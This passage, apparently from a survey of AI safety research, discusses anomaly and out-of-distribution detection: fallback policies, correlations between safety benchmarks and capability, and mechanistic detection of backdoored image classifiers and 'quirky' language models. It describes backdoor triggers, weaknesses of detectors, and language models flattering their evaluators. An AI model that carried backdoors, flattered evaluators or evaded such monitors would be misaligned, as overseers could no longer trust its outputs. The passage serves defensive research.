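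Some fallbacks also require the system to act cautiously before it detects an unfamiliar input. For example, a helicopter can dive safely only while it still has room to pull out. Under reachability analysis, a system may pursue its task only while a known, conservative policy could still return it to a safe state. Keeping that option open may reduce performance on ordinary inputs. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues knew of no work that had combined such policies with the detection of out-of-distribution failures.

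A system that detects an unfamiliar input can gather more information instead of stopping. Amodei and colleagues suggest that a robot that cannot understand a command in a noisy room could move closer to the speaker. An agent unsure about a chemical reaction could first try it in a controlled setting. Both actions reduce the system's uncertainty without requiring a person to intervene.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is most likely to help where the system has an easy, low-risk fallback and nothing is urgent. The insect classifier that Dietterich described could set an unfamiliar specimen aside for an expert. But if a self-driving car detects an unfamiliar input at speed, braking may itself be dangerous.

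A detector could make an AI system less safe if people trust it too much. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss the objection that safety research may create a false sense of security and lead companies to deploy models sooner. They reply that many companies already lack credible safety efforts, but agree that the field should guard against this risk.

### Is better detection just greater capability?

A more capable model often detects anomalies better, but it may also be more dangerous if misused. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask safety researchers to improve a safety measure without advancing general capability. They found that ImageNet accuracy and anomaly detection were correlated across many models, but that some methods improved detection more than their gains in accuracy would predict.

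By this standard, the Berkeley group's own work is mixed. Replacing the MSP with MaxLogit leaves the classifier's answers unchanged, and Outlier Exposure usually lowers accuracy slightly, so neither improves detection by making the classifier more capable. But Hendrycks and Mazeika list pretraining and self-supervised learning, the subjects of two of the group's 2019 papers, as advances in capability that also help with monitoring.

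Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied this concern quantitatively in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting progress in capability as progress in safety. Hendrycks contributed the idea for the paper, and Mazeika is a coauthor. The team gathered the results of 27 base language models and 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability. For each group, they used the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most as a capability score. For the chat models, this score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in results. They then calculated how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

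A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and Ren and colleagues count anything below 40% as low. For chat models, the correlation was 82.2% for ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, and 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could therefore improve either score just by training a more capable model. Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards, had correlations between −28% and −43%, so more capable models tended to resist them less well.

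Ren and colleagues did not test anomaly detection, so their results neither support nor refute the claim that it is separate from capability. They say they left out areas without well-established benchmarks, including anomaly detection. This reason is surprising because, in the same discussion, they cite OpenOOD v1.5 as an example of a field where researchers usually compare methods on the same model. Such comparisons keep researchers from mistaking a better model for a better detector. But Ren and colleagues warn that researchers easily abandon such customs once a score becomes popular.

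The closest area they did test is calibration. Across ImageNet classifiers, one common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 98.5% with accuracy. Another, the root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 15.2%. To explain the difference, they split the Brier score into two parts:

E[(*a(c)* − *c*)²] + E[*a(c)*(1 − *a(c)*)]

Here *c* is the model's confidence and *a(c)* is how often it is right at that confidence. The first part is the calibration error. The second part shrinks as a good model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24.

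An AUROC based on the MSP tends to rise with accuracy, so it may have a similar weakness when researchers compare different models. Bitterwolf and colleagues no longer found this link once they used the best score for each network, so detection is at least partly separate from capability. Comparing methods on one fixed model still gives better evidence that a new detection method works.

### Unusual reasons for an ordinary answer

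Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing inside a model, so it might catch hazards whose inputs and outputs look normal. Christiano and Xu described the idea in 2022. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) illustrates it with an image classifier that contains a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes its answer when a trigger appears. The classifier may answer "airplane" because the picture shows an airplane, or because a checkerboard pattern has activated the backdoor. The detector is meant to tell these cases apart without a full explanation of how the network works.

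Mallen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, tested a simple detector on language models they had trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to use a faulty rule when it contained Bob. At every layer, a small classifier called a probe produced a number from the model's internal activity. The detector learned the usual pattern of these numbers from easy questions with Alice's name, and used the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far a new case departed from it. It then had to distinguish hard questions with Bob's name from hard questions with Alice's. This models a situation where people can check a system's answers to easy questions but not to hard ones.

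A detector could partly succeed at this test by recognising the name Alice. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made that harder by using 16 names for each kind of behaviour and testing detectors on names they had not learned from. One detector they used for this comparison did worse or about the same on every task except modular addition, so part of the earlier success probably came from the names.

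Johnston and colleagues then tried many kinds of detector on two models. The best had an average AUROC of 93.6% with Mistral 7B and 79.1% with Llama 3.1 8B. These detectors had the advantage of also using unlabelled examples from the test. On tasks other than arithmetic, the averages for Llama were all below 80%, and many were close to chance. In some of these tasks, Llama had never learned to behave differently for the two groups of names, so there was little to detect. But detection was also poor for questions about city populations and the sentiment of texts, where Llama had learned to behave differently.

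The population task also had a flaw. The correct answer was always "true" for the easy questions and always "false" for the hard ones, so even normal test questions differed sharply from the ones the detector had learned from. A detector of unusual processing can therefore mistakenly react to a harmless change, just as a detector of unusual inputs can.

Using several detectors together may not help much. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend layers of protection, so that one can catch what another misses. But in Johnston and colleagues' tests, different detectors tended to do well or poorly on the same tasks. They concluded that the technique might be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use would probably require better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

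Keenan and colleagues make many small random changes to the network's weights and record how the loss on each input varies, rather than examining the model's internal activity directly. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, their losses should vary in similar ways. Suppose four altered copies of a network have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on a trusted airplane picture. On a new airplane picture, their losses are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, which gives a correlation of 0.99. On a picture with the trigger, they are 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, which gives a correlation of zero. For image classifiers, the method averages a new picture's correlations with the trusted examples in each class and takes the highest average. A low result suggests an anomaly. Because the new picture has no label, the method calculates its loss as if the network's own answer were correct.

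Keenan and colleagues also explain why a backdoor should stand out. Changing the weights in some directions quickly damages ordinary performance, while changing them in others hardly affects it. A backdoor that relied on the sensitive directions would worsen the network's answers on normal inputs, and ordinary testing would probably expose it. A well-hidden backdoor should therefore depend mainly on the other directions, which trusted examples use little.

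The results on backdoors are strong. Across seven attacks and four image datasets, the method averaged 0.93 on a standard rating of backdoor defences, compared with 0.83 for the next best. With language models, its AUROC was at least 98% for each type of backdoor, including cases where the model's internal activity was disguised in a way that defeated other detectors. The evidence that it can also detect OOD images is only preliminary. The method also takes more computation than a softmax score because it runs each input through many altered copies of the network.

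These experiments use backdoors because researchers cannot easily obtain models that deceive people without being trained to. Researchers do not yet know whether success on planted backdoors carries over to behaviour that develops naturally. The method also needs trusted examples on which the model is known to behave normally. Johnston and colleagues mention that language models can learn to flatter the people who evaluate them. If a model flatters its evaluators in the trusted examples too, the detector will learn to treat flattery as normal.
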